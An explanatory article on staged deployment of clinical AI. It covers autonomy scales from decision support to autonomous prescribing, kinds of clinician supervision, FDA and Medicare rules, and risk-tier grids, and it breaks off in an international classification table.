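# Staged deployment of AI in medicine: starting with assistance, sorting uses by risk, and the dispute over fully autonomous systems

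## What it means for clinical AI to assist or to act alone

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that does part of the work of patient care, such as reading a scan, estimating a risk, writing up a visit, or suggesting and ordering a treatment. Health systems usually hand over this work gradually, an approach called staged deployment. Many begin with software that advises a clinician or drafts something for the clinician to correct. They let it do more only as evidence accumulates, and they ask for stronger evidence and closer supervision where a mistake could do more harm.

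Anyone who runs or judges a staged deployment needs a clear distinction between software that helps a clinician decide and software that acts without one. Regulators have not settled on that distinction. Utah already lets AI take part in renewing prescriptions, and slides on a State of Utah website list the definition of autonomous versus assistive AI among the gaps in regulation.

### The technology and the rules around it

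A prediction model uses data from a patient's record, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, to estimate the probability of an event, such as the patient developing sepsis within a day. A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text and produces text. Clinicians use it to draft notes and letters and to answer questions. Developers also connect language models to other software to build agents, which can look up a record, check a guideline and prepare an order in sequence.

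Clinical decision support is an older and broader term for any software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient when a decision is due. Some of this software contains no AI. For example, a fixed rule can trigger a warning that two drugs interact.

A tool's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a tool has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. It flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It also flags 180 of the 900 who do not have the disease, so two in three alarms are false. A clinician who checks each alarm has a chance to discard the false ones, but if alarms start treatment automatically, 180 people get treatment they do not need.

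In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The agency updated its guidance in January 2026. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who had recently joined an AI company writes that, under this guidance, software is exempt from device regulation if it lets a doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation. The physician adds that the exemption covers only AI with a doctor in the loop. Whether a tool assists a doctor or acts alone therefore affects whether the FDA examines it. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical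 AI.

### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale that runs from informational support (A0) through advisory decision support (A1), human-confirmed execution (A2) and bounded delegated action (A3) to adaptive autonomous management (A4). They set the level by whether the software has authority to carry out an action and whether a person authorises that action for the particular patient. They use other features, such as how far ahead the software plans and whether its scope can change, to describe the system further.

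The scale has two main boundaries. Liu and Liu call the one between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a computer system can execute, such as a completed prescription, but a clinician must still give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the action is carried out. The delegation boundary is between A2 and A3. At A3, the software may carry out the action without anyone authorising the case at the time.

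Renewing a prescription, a routine task, shows what changes from level to level. A man of 62 takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure tablet, and his supply runs out next week. Last month a blood test at another hospital showed high potassium, which lisinopril can make worse. The result never reached the record that the software reads, so the software treats the renewal as routine, which a doctor who knew of the test would not do.

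| Level | What the software does | Who decides on this renewal | Who can stop the error, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Shows that the tablets are running out, with recent blood pressure readings | The doctor | The doctor, before writing a prescription |
| A1 | Recommends a 90-day renewal | The doctor | The doctor, before writing a prescription |
| A2 | Fills in the prescription and holds it for approval | The doctor, by approving it | The doctor, up to the moment of approval |
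| A3 | Checks the request against fixed conditions, then sends the prescription to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor | No clinician; clinicians agreed the conditions beforehand | The pharmacist, before handing over the tablets; a doctor only afterwards |
| A4 | Manages the man's blood pressure for months, renewing tablets, changing doses and ordering tests | No clinician | The pharmacist, at each prescription; a doctor, if the case comes up in monitoring or the software passes it on |

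The pharmacist and the patient, who may remember the blood test, could catch a mistake in the first three rows too. But the doctor is best placed to ask about the test, and the doctor's role gets smaller further down the table.

The same doctor decides at every level from A0 to A2, but does progressively less of the work that could catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. At A1 the doctor has to open the prescribing screen and choose the drug and dose, and may look at the blood results while doing so. At A2 the prescription is already written and the doctor releases it with one click, so it matters that the authorisation is informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves forty renewals in a batch without opening them has not met that condition.

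At A3, no one reviews this man's case this week. The software follows rules that people wrote some months ago for patients like him, so the safety of his renewal depends on whether they thought about missing data. A rule that blocks renewals when the last potassium result is high would not stop this one, because the software has no potassium result for him. A rule that sends every patient without a recent potassium result to a doctor might have caught the problem.

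Utah's prescription pilots also move from assisting to acting alone. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician reviews each refill before it reaches the pharmacist in the first phase, while in the second the AI may send refills to the pharmacist without that review. A physician can approve a refill directly or through a protocol set for the AI, so a licensed physician's name appears on the prescription in both phases. The name is therefore poor evidence that anyone reviewed the case.

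The error at A3 is one wrong renewal, but an A4 system would manage the man's blood pressure for months. If his readings stayed high, it might raise the dose, which could push his potassium up further, and each new decision would be based on the same incomplete record.

Liu and Liu propose the scale in a viewpoint article. They apply it to documented systems and hypothetical cases to show how the classification works, and they say independent researchers still have to test whether different people would assign the same level to the same use. In their view, A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task, so not every tool should move to a higher one.

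### Why the level belongs to a task and not to a product

Liu and Liu assign an autonomy level to each pairing of a task and an action within a clinic's workflow. One program might display blood pressure readings (A0), draft renewals for a doctor to approve (A2), and send patients reminders to book a blood test with nobody checking each message (A3). If a second clinic bought the same program and switched off the approval step for renewals, its renewals would be at A3, even though the code is identical. Whether the product is autonomous therefore depends on the action and the clinic.

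The potential for harm also depends on the action. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, compares planning the stages of an orthodontic aligner with preparing bone for surgery. Software could have similar freedom in both, but a dentist can correct an aligner plan much more easily than a cut in bone. Shujaat also draws on automation research that treats gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out as separate stages. A system can be highly automated at one stage and not at another, so a single label for the whole device doesn't show which stage carries the risk.

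Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what a system is capable of. They define their own five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On this view, a very capable model is at A1 if the hospital gives it no power to prepare orders, and a crude rule-based program is at A3 if it sends prescriptions by itself. Replacing the model with a better one doesn't change the level unless its permissions change too.

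Classifying by task creates more record-keeping. A hospital with a hundred tools may end up with several hundred entries to keep current, and Liu and Liu list implementation burden among the things that still need evaluation. Lawmakers may prefer broader categories. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation, published by Utah officials in November 2026, that would require a hospital to state in writing which of three classes each of its tools belongs to. Assigning each tool to one class suits a tool that does one thing better than a program that performs several tasks, such as displaying, drafting and sending.

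### Assistive, autonomous and fully autonomous

Assistive AI (A0, A1 and A2) informs, drafts or recommends while a clinician decides each case. Autonomous AI (A3 and A4) produces output that takes effect for a patient without a clinician authorising that case. Bounded autonomy is permission to act without case-by-case approval, but only for a defined task, patient group and set of actions, as in the A3 renewal. A fully autonomous system handles a clinical function from start to finish, including hard cases, with no clinician deciding, so an A4 system that passes difficult patients to a doctor is not fully autonomous.

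Other writers use these words differently. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US nonprofit that evaluates health technology, uses four levels and illustrates them with blood pressure treatment. At Level 1 (assistive), a device displays readings. At Level 2 (semi-autonomous), the AI recommends a change of medication and a clinician must approve it. At Level 3 (supervised autonomy), the AI tells patients to change their dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. At Level 4, the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight. In its report on a November 2025 workshop, PHTI placed most existing tools at Levels 1 and 2, found Level 3 limited in practice and called Level 4 hypothetical.

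The top and bottom of the two scales match fairly well. In the middle, PHTI's Level 2 covers both A1 and A2, so it does not separate advice from a prescription that needs only a click. The name "semi-autonomous" is also misleading, because a clinician approves every change at Level 2, which makes these tools assistive.

An older set of labels, used in the American Medical Association's billing codes, divides AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software detects something and points it out, augmentative software analyses or measures it for a doctor to interpret, and autonomous software interprets it without a doctor. Because these labels depend on who interprets the data, a program that makes a diagnosis unaided can count as autonomous even if nothing happens until a doctor acts on its conclusion. Liu and Liu's scale would put that program at A1.

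People often use "fully autonomous" even more loosely. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses the term for agents that run a whole workflow but hand exceptions to people. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, that applies it to any AI that may diagnose or prescribe without human supervision of each case. A system at A3 could meet that definition.

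*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) argues that an AI prescriber resembles heavily supervised decision support more than an autonomous agent if it declines low-confidence cases, brings in clinicians according to the type of uncertainty, and exposes its reasoning for audit. The paper is right that these safeguards would leave the system little freedom, but the system is still autonomous for any patient whose prescription it sends without a clinician deciding the case.

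### Three kinds of supervision

Under approval before action, a clinician must authorise each AI output before it affects the patient. Under review after action, the AI acts and a clinician checks every case afterwards. Under a sampled audit, the AI also acts first, but a clinician checks only a fraction of the cases.

Suppose the software wrongly decides to renew the man's lisinopril on a Monday morning. Under approval before action, a doctor can refuse the renewal, and the pharmacy never receives the prescription. Under review after action, a doctor who checks that afternoon may reach the pharmacy before the man collects the tablets, while one who checks on Friday may find that he has been taking them for days. Under a sampled audit, a doctor will most likely never check this renewal.

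Reviewing an AI's actions afterward takes about as much of a clinician's time as approving them beforehand, because someone still reads every case. Patients wait less, but some errors are found only after the AI has acted. This can be acceptable when the action is easy to undo. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, concludes that oversight matters most before irreversible or high-consequence actions, and warns against adding it as a nominal last step.

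Only the sampled audit saves much clinician time. It can be used to estimate how often the software goes wrong, but it offers little protection to any one patient. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a Utah pilot that plans to check about 10 percent of renewals at random once physicians have reviewed the first 250 in a drug class. At that rate, each wrong renewal has a 90 percent chance of going unchecked. If the software makes five such errors, there is about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that the sample contains none of them. It takes 29 errors before the audit has a 95 percent chance of including even one, and the auditor must then recognise it.

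People use "human in the loop" for all three arrangements. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, reserves the phrase for approval before action and says "on the loop" when the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. Usage elsewhere is less strict, and "human oversight" is even less specific. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to cover approval checkpoints, on-the-loop monitoring and batch review. A hospital that reports a human in the loop has therefore not said whether a clinician saw each case, or whether that happened before or after the patient was exposed to the result.

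Utah's draft legislation defines "meaningful review" in unusually exact terms. Nonalgorithmic reports that a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or confirming only that the system ran would not count. The draft also rules out arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it, because it does not treat silence as approval. Finally, it excludes review by clinicians who look at each case in advance but have too heavy a workload or too little information to judge individual outputs properly.

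## Why health systems start with assistive tools

Most of the AI now in clinics and hospitals leaves each decision to a clinician. In a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 66 percent of US physicians reported using AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier. A federal survey found that 71 percent of US hospitals had predictive models built into their patient records in 2024. Use has almost certainly grown since. Neither survey separates assistive from autonomous tools, but hospital leaders describe a clear preference for assistive ones. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*, Neal Chawla, chief medical information officer at WakeMed in North Carolina, says the hospital starts with small pilots among engaged clinicians and has always kept a human between the AI and the patient.

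Health systems prefer assistive tools partly for safety. Other reasons have more to do with law, money and habit, and would hold even if an autonomous tool were just as safe.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and uses a language model to draft the visit note. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it. Writing notes takes a large part of a doctor's day, so a hospital can hope to save doctors time without giving software any role in treatment decisions.

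Two research teams published randomised trials of AI scribes in 2025. Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. After two months, physicians with Nabla had cut their writing time per note by 9.5 percent relative to the control group. The difference for DAX Copilot was 1.7 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Physicians in both scribe groups used the software in only about a third of their visits, so the trial measured the effect of offering a scribe. The saving in visits where a doctor used one may be larger. In surveys, both scribe groups reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload than the control group.

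In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, Afshar and colleagues studied 66 clinicians over 24 weeks. Every clinician eventually received an AI scribe, with start times assigned at random. Scores for exhaustion and disengagement improved once clinicians had the scribe. Professional fulfilment also rose slightly, but that could have been chance. The clinicians knew when they had the scribe and rated their own wellbeing, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

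Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues reported that the scribes' drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. These reports cover only the errors that physicians noticed. Counting all errors would require comparing the notes with the recordings. Neither team set out to measure whether patients fared better.

### Catching errors and learning from them

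The main safety argument for assistive tools is that a clinician can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Suppose a patient says penicillin once gave her a rash, and an AI scribe writes that she has no allergies. A doctor who reads the draft note can correct it before another doctor relies on it to prescribe an antibiotic.

Omissions are harder to catch. If the patient also mentioned that she had stopped taking her blood thinner and the scribe left that out, nothing in the draft would look wrong. To notice the omission, the doctor has to remember the conversation, but the scribe is meant to spare the doctor from keeping track of it. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect scribes to soon suggest diagnoses based on conversations that clinicians do not closely remember. They also point out that a summary with too little information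 can cause a patient to miss needed care, while one with too much can make the important detail hard to find. Requiring approval before action therefore gives clinicians a chance to catch errors but doesn't ensure that they will, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt.

Clinicians' corrections also help a hospital find the tool's recurring errors. If doctors keep correcting the same drug name, the hospital can report the fault to the vendor or stop using the tool for visits involving that drug. An autonomous tool produces no such record unless the hospital pays someone to review its work.

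But corrections are a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and doctors fix 30 of them. The logged error rate is 3 percent, but the true rate is 5 percent. If the clinic gets busier and doctors fix only 15, the logged rate falls to 1.5 percent, and the tool appears to have improved even though doctors are just catching fewer of its errors. Before a hospital uses corrections as evidence for giving a tool more autonomy, it has to know how carefully its clinicians were reading the drafts.

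### Responsibility and acceptance

A doctor who signs a note or a prescription is responsible for it. Hospitals, insurers and medical boards already know how to handle that arrangement, but with an autonomous tool, they have to work out who is responsible for its decisions. Jason La Marca of Mission Community Hospital in Los Angeles told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians must be able to accept, reject or modify what an AI suggests.

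Keeping a doctor responsible solves an administrative problem, but it makes patients safer only if the doctor has the time and information to judge the AI's output. Otherwise the doctor takes the blame for errors that nobody could realistically have caught. The same issue recurs in the legal debate over autonomous systems.

There is less evidence that staff and patients accept assistive tools more readily. Physicians in the scribe trial left the software off in most visits, even though they reported benefits from it. In PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), an account of a workshop with health system leaders, insurers and developers, one clinician hoped to move beyond assistive AI because it "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians." The clinician was referring to blood pressure readings and recommendations that arrive between visits. Clinicians may welcome a scribe that takes over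 work they already had but resent a monitoring tool if it creates new work, although both are assistive.

In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60 percent of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. The question described assistive AI. The result shows unease about AI in care generally, but not how much a doctor's approval reduces that unease.

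### Which software escapes device review

US law gives developers a reason to keep a clinician in charge. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
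- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that sends a prescription by itself fails the last two conditions, because no professional receives a recommendation to review. An assistive program that flags possible bleeding on a brain scan also counts as a device, even if a radiologist makes every decision, because it analyses an image. An AI scribe that only drafts notes usually avoids device regulation because its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat anything.

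On 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on how it applies these conditions. Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, describes the main changes in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*.

- Software can generally avoid device regulation when it gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate. The agency's earlier guidance had favoured software that offered a list of options.
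- Software can draw on certain clinical summaries, such as a hospital discharge summary, without becoming a device.
- Developers have to disclose less about how the software reaches its recommendations.

The agency also placed software that ranks a patient's possible diagnoses outside device regulation. It still treats software for time-sensitive decisions as a device, but the boundary is unclear. Ranji notes that the agency's examples of exempt software include tools that recommend antibiotics for an infection or intravenous fluids for an electrolyte imbalance, and both problems can be urgent in a hospital patient.

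The legal advantage of assistive tools also depends on the FDA enforcing the rules against autonomous ones. Ranji observes that a program that does clinical tasks in place of clinicians would seem to be a medical device. Yet when Utah announced its prescription pilot with Doctronic, the FDA had not tried to regulate the company's software.

### How Medicare pays for clinical work

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, sets a price for each of more than 10,000 doctors' services. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) explains that each price reflects the relative time, effort and practice costs the service requires. This system suits tools that make doctors faster. If an AI scribe saves enough time for two more appointments a day, the clinic can bill for both. But if software adjusts a patient's blood pressure tablets without an appointment, the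 clinic may lose the income from a visit and have nothing to bill instead.

PHTI rates payment per service as a good fit for blood pressure care without AI, a partial fit with assistive AI and a poor fit with autonomous AI. Its workshop participants also warned that if assistive AI shortens each appointment but Medicare keeps paying the same price, clinics can see more patients with less effort and total spending rises.

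The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, released its final payment rules for 2027 on 4 November 2026. The physician rule still ties payment to clinicians' work. KFF reports that it lowers rates by an average of 2.31 percent for most physicians, largely because a temporary increase from Congress expires. The rule also tightens payment for remote monitoring, in which patients send readings such as blood pressure from home. According to National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* (2026), the billing clinician must discuss the monitoring with the patient at a visit before it starts, and CMS emphasised that the clinician must stay meaningfully involved. From 2029, monitoring staff must be direct employees of the clinician or practice. A practice can still buy software from an outside company, but it cannot bill for monitoring that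 no clinician oversees.

CMS made a larger change for software in its hospital outpatient rule. In July it proposed a category called software as a medical service, for clinical software that analyses patient data and produces a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation (Becker's Payer Issues, *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*). The proposal placed such software temporarily in payment groups for new technology (Reed Smith, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*, 2026). Medicare recognised the category in November, but officials are still working out what some of these services are worth, according to Bettelheim's *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (2026).

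Vektor Medical (2026) makes software that uses an ordinary heart tracing to locate the source of an abnormal rhythm before a doctor treats it. Until now, Medicare could include payment for this analysis in the payment for the procedure, so a hospital that bought the software might earn nothing extra. The final rule makes the analysis eligible for separate payment from 1 January 2027.

Hospitals can also claim a Medicare supplement for some inpatient software. Mondaq's *CMS Greenlights Enhanced Payments For AI Technology In CT Imaging* (2026) describes one for a tool from Aidoc that helps clinicians decide which body scans to read first. The supplement began in October 2026, lasts three years, and covers up to 65 percent of the tool's cost in qualifying cases. Like Vektor's tool, Aidoc's informs a clinician, who then decides.

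*American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* (National Law Review) describes an AMA proposal to let hospitals bill for algorithms that interpret scans, blood tests or heart recordings without a physician doing the analysis. Such tools would still be assistive if a physician decided what to do with the result. Nursing organisations object that hospitals could bill for an algorithm's work while bedside nurses still could not bill for their own.

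Medicare is also testing a payment model that favours more automation. Under ACCESS, a ten-year programme for chronic conditions that began in July 2026, CMS pays half the fee upfront and withholds the rest until patients reach agreed outcomes. PHTI notes that the rates are low enough to give participants a strong incentive to automate. More than 150 organisations have joined. The CMS roadmap for clinical AI, published in November, would extend outcome-based payment, which may weaken the financial case for involving a clinician in every decision.

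For now, uncertain payment pushes hospitals towards administrative uses of AI. Bettelheim cites the Bipartisan Policy Center's finding that health systems prioritise administrative AI because its financial benefits are more reliable. This helps to explain why AI scribes spread early, since a hospital benefits when doctors finish their notes sooner, even without a new billing code.

### What researchers are testing

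Registered studies give a view of what may come next. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to find and classify 8,532 AI studies in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The classification has four levels of autonomy:

1. The AI runs silently and does not affect care.
2. The AI advises a clinician.
3. The AI is part of the workflow, for example by raising alerts or reordering a queue.
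4. The AI changes treatment without a person having to review each decision.

Rokach gives a total only for Level 4, which has 184 studies, or about 2 percent. Of these, 125 cover systems that adjust insulin based on a patient's glucose readings. Most of the others control anaesthesia, breathing support, blood pressure drugs or nerve stimulation. In each of these areas, a device can measure the patient's state continuously and correct the treatment within minutes.

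Rokach also sorts the studies by stage of development. Among the remaining 98 percent, 3,368 studies (39 percent of the total) test the effect of giving recommendations to clinicians or patients. This group comes closest to a count of assistive AI in trials. The AI does not affect care in the other 59 percent, which includes 3,259 studies that test software on existing data and 1,802 that run it silently.

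The figure of 184 probably understates autonomy, because some studies at Rokach's Levels 2 and 3 would count as autonomous under the definition used here. Level 3 includes automated order entry that clinicians need not be able to override in each case, and Level 2 has a subgroup in which the AI's output triggers an action without mandatory review. The labels may also be unreliable. Under them, ear, nose and throat medicine is surprisingly the largest specialty, with 1,994 studies compared with 1,295 for cancer. Rokach attributes this to the many tools for endoscopy and hearing tests, but a classification error could also explain it.

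### Does the assistive label let tools avoid testing?

Goodman and Morgan, researchers at the University of Maryland School of Medicine, warn that the FDA's January guidance could let many generative AI tools, such as those that suggest diagnoses or take a patient's history, reach clinics without the agency's vetting. They think these tools would probably have needed FDA sign-off before. Such tools can influence a decision even when the doctor makes it. If a program ranks five possible diagnoses and leaves out the right one, the doctor may never order the test that would have found it.

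In a second federal change, the office that certifies electronic health records dropped its requirement for model cards in October 2026. Model cards are standard descriptions of how a predictive tool was built and tested. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the office also ended related documentation and annual review requirements. Hospitals can still ask vendors for the same information, but they have to negotiate for it.

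Defenders of the lighter rules can reply that exempting a tool from federal review does not always mean losing strong evidence. The FDA clears many devices because they resemble products already on sale, often without a trial in patients. Hospitals also run their own reviews. Becker's Hospital Review describes a New Jersey health system that requires vendors to answer detailed questions about bias, retraining and invented output, and an Indiana system that validates tools that influence diagnosis or treatment in several rounds. A hospital can test a tool on its own patients, which a national regulator cannot do for every site.

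This reply holds for hospitals that do the testing, but many have not done it. Nong and colleagues, in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), analysed a 2023 survey and found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on the hospital's own data. Only 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals with little money and few technical staff are the least able to make up for the lack of federal review.

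Goodman and Morgan see real benefits in these tools for patients who struggle to get care, and they do not ask hospitals to stop using them. They want controlled studies of how clinicians respond to AI output, larger trials that follow real decisions and patient outcomes, and evaluation of products already in use. The companies that sell the tools will hold much of the data for that work, and independent researchers will be able to use it only if those companies agree to share it.

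## Sorting uses into risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of uses that share the same requirements for evidence and supervision. A use's tier depends only partly on its autonomy level. Software that texts patients a reminder and software that changes their insulin may both act at A3, with no clinician authorising the case, but a hospital would be unwise to test and supervise them in the same way.

### What determines the tier

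How independently a tool acts affects how many of its errors reach patients. How much each error matters depends on how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed. Severe harms are often the irreversible ones, but not always. Very low blood sugar can kill, yet a patient who is treated in time usually recovers fully. Removing the wrong tooth is less serious but permanent.

How quickly an error causes harm determines which kind of supervision can help. Too much insulin can leave a patient unconscious within hours, so a Friday review of Monday's doses comes too late. Too low a dose of a cholesterol drug causes harm over years, so an annual review may well catch it.

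The right tier also depends on whether the person who receives the output can check it. A radiologist can look at the scan that the software flagged, but a patient advised by a phone app to take four more units of insulin usually has no way to judge the number. A doctor may also be unable to check a risk score that software derives from patterns in a heart tracing that no human can read. Approval by a professional therefore justifies a lower tier only if the professional has something to check the output against.

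It is safer for a committee to start from the worst realistic error than to score each of these properties and take the average. With an average, a tool that scored as low-risk on several properties would be rated moderate even if a wrong output could kill a patient within the hour. It is also safer to lower the tier only for a safeguard that the hospital has seen work.

### The FDA's two-axis grid

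On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency proposed placing each device function on a grid. One axis is what the function does and how independently it does it. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no regulatory force. The agency states on its page for the paper that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

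*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell, lists four positions on the activity axis. These correspond roughly to Liu and Liu's proposed levels.

| Position on the FDA's activity axis | Example | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Shows a person's risk of a future heart attack or stroke | A0 |
| Informational, action-directing | Strongly urges a person to seek emergency care | A1 |
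| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Starts a set of hospital orders under a clinician's supervision | A2, or A3 if the clinician only watches |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribes an antibiotic with no professional supervising | A3 or A4 |

The match is only approximate. "Supervised" could mean that a clinician approves each action or only watches and can step in. The FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as taking action, while Liu and Liu's scale puts a program that only displays its diagnosis at A1. The FDA's "fully autonomous" is broader than the definition given earlier, because it can include systems that pass difficult patients to a doctor.

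The agency's examples show why it wants a second axis. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice to use hydrocortisone, a mild steroid cream, on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. If the advice is wrong, the itching lasts longer. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high on the grid. The software only gives information in these cases too, but a person who follows bad advice could die.

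Among functions that take action, the FDA rates prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. In the strep case, a test has already settled the diagnosis, and a fixed rule can check for the main remaining dangers, such as an allergy. Clot-dissolving drugs help when a clot has blocked an artery in the brain, but they can be fatal when the stroke is caused by bleeding. Brain tissue also dies while treatment is delayed, so a doctor has little time to check the software's decision.

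Much of the paper concerns cases that are hard to classify. The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. For example, the message "people with your readings usually take 14 units" is close to an instruction even with a disclaimer.

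The agency is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an output. It raises a similar question about generalists who use tools built around specialist knowledge, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency may also place laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing higher on the consequences axis, even though they don't direct anyone to act, because users often cannot verify the outputs.

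Tools that assess how urgently someone needs care can do harm by underestimating the urgency or by overestimating it. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about chest pain and 20 of them are having a heart attack. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses none of the 20, but it also sends 980 people who did not need to go. Those people face cost and anxiety, some of them will ignore the next warning, and the emergency department fills up. A developer therefore can't make such a tool safe just by making it more cautious.

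A function's position on the grid would determine how much testing the FDA requires before sale and how much monitoring afterwards, but the agency has not specified the requirements for each position. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out this gap. It adds that the grid doesn't help developers work out whether their software is a medical device, and that it is unclear how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). A hospital can use the grid to compare its tools, but it will have to write the requirements itself.

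### Comments on the grid

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 submissions with conflicting advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but objects that the FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also worries that if a small change in wording could move a product into a much more demanding category, companies would design their products to avoid that category. A developer might replace "take 12 units" with "typical range 10 to 14 units" to look less directive, without making patients any safer.

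These two requests conflict because objective criteria create boundaries. One way to ease the conflict is to add requirements one at a time as risk rises, so that a developer who crosses a boundary needs one more test rather than a whole new programme of evidence.

The Chamber also opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future visit with one that recommends an immediate change of medication, and wants the FDA to consider every step between the output and the clinical action, including review by a qualified person. This test is sound and fits the question of who can check the output. But a future visit protects a patient only if she waits for it before acting, and she may stop taking her tablets as soon as she reads that they can damage the kidneys.

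In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device regulation specialist, matches the grid's two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. As software acts more independently, fewer people are there to stop an error, so harm becomes more likely. But independence affects the chance that an error gets through, not how often the software makes one, so an error-prone assistive tool can hurt more people than a more accurate autonomous one.

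Commentators also disagree about how much of the approach would need new law. Lenz thinks the proposals for the period before sale fit existing processes, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts that the approach as a whole would almost certainly need new legislation.

Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, has released a discussion draft of a bill that would divide AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that the committee expects this division to bring rigorous scrutiny to higher-risk tools and easier access to lower-risk ones. The FDA still intends to issue formal guidance. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative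 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites an interview in which Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, said to expect both broad guidance and narrower documents on particular topics.

### International and European categories

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, published a close precursor to the FDA's grid. It sorts software that is a medical device in its own right into four categories, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information contributes to care.

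| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
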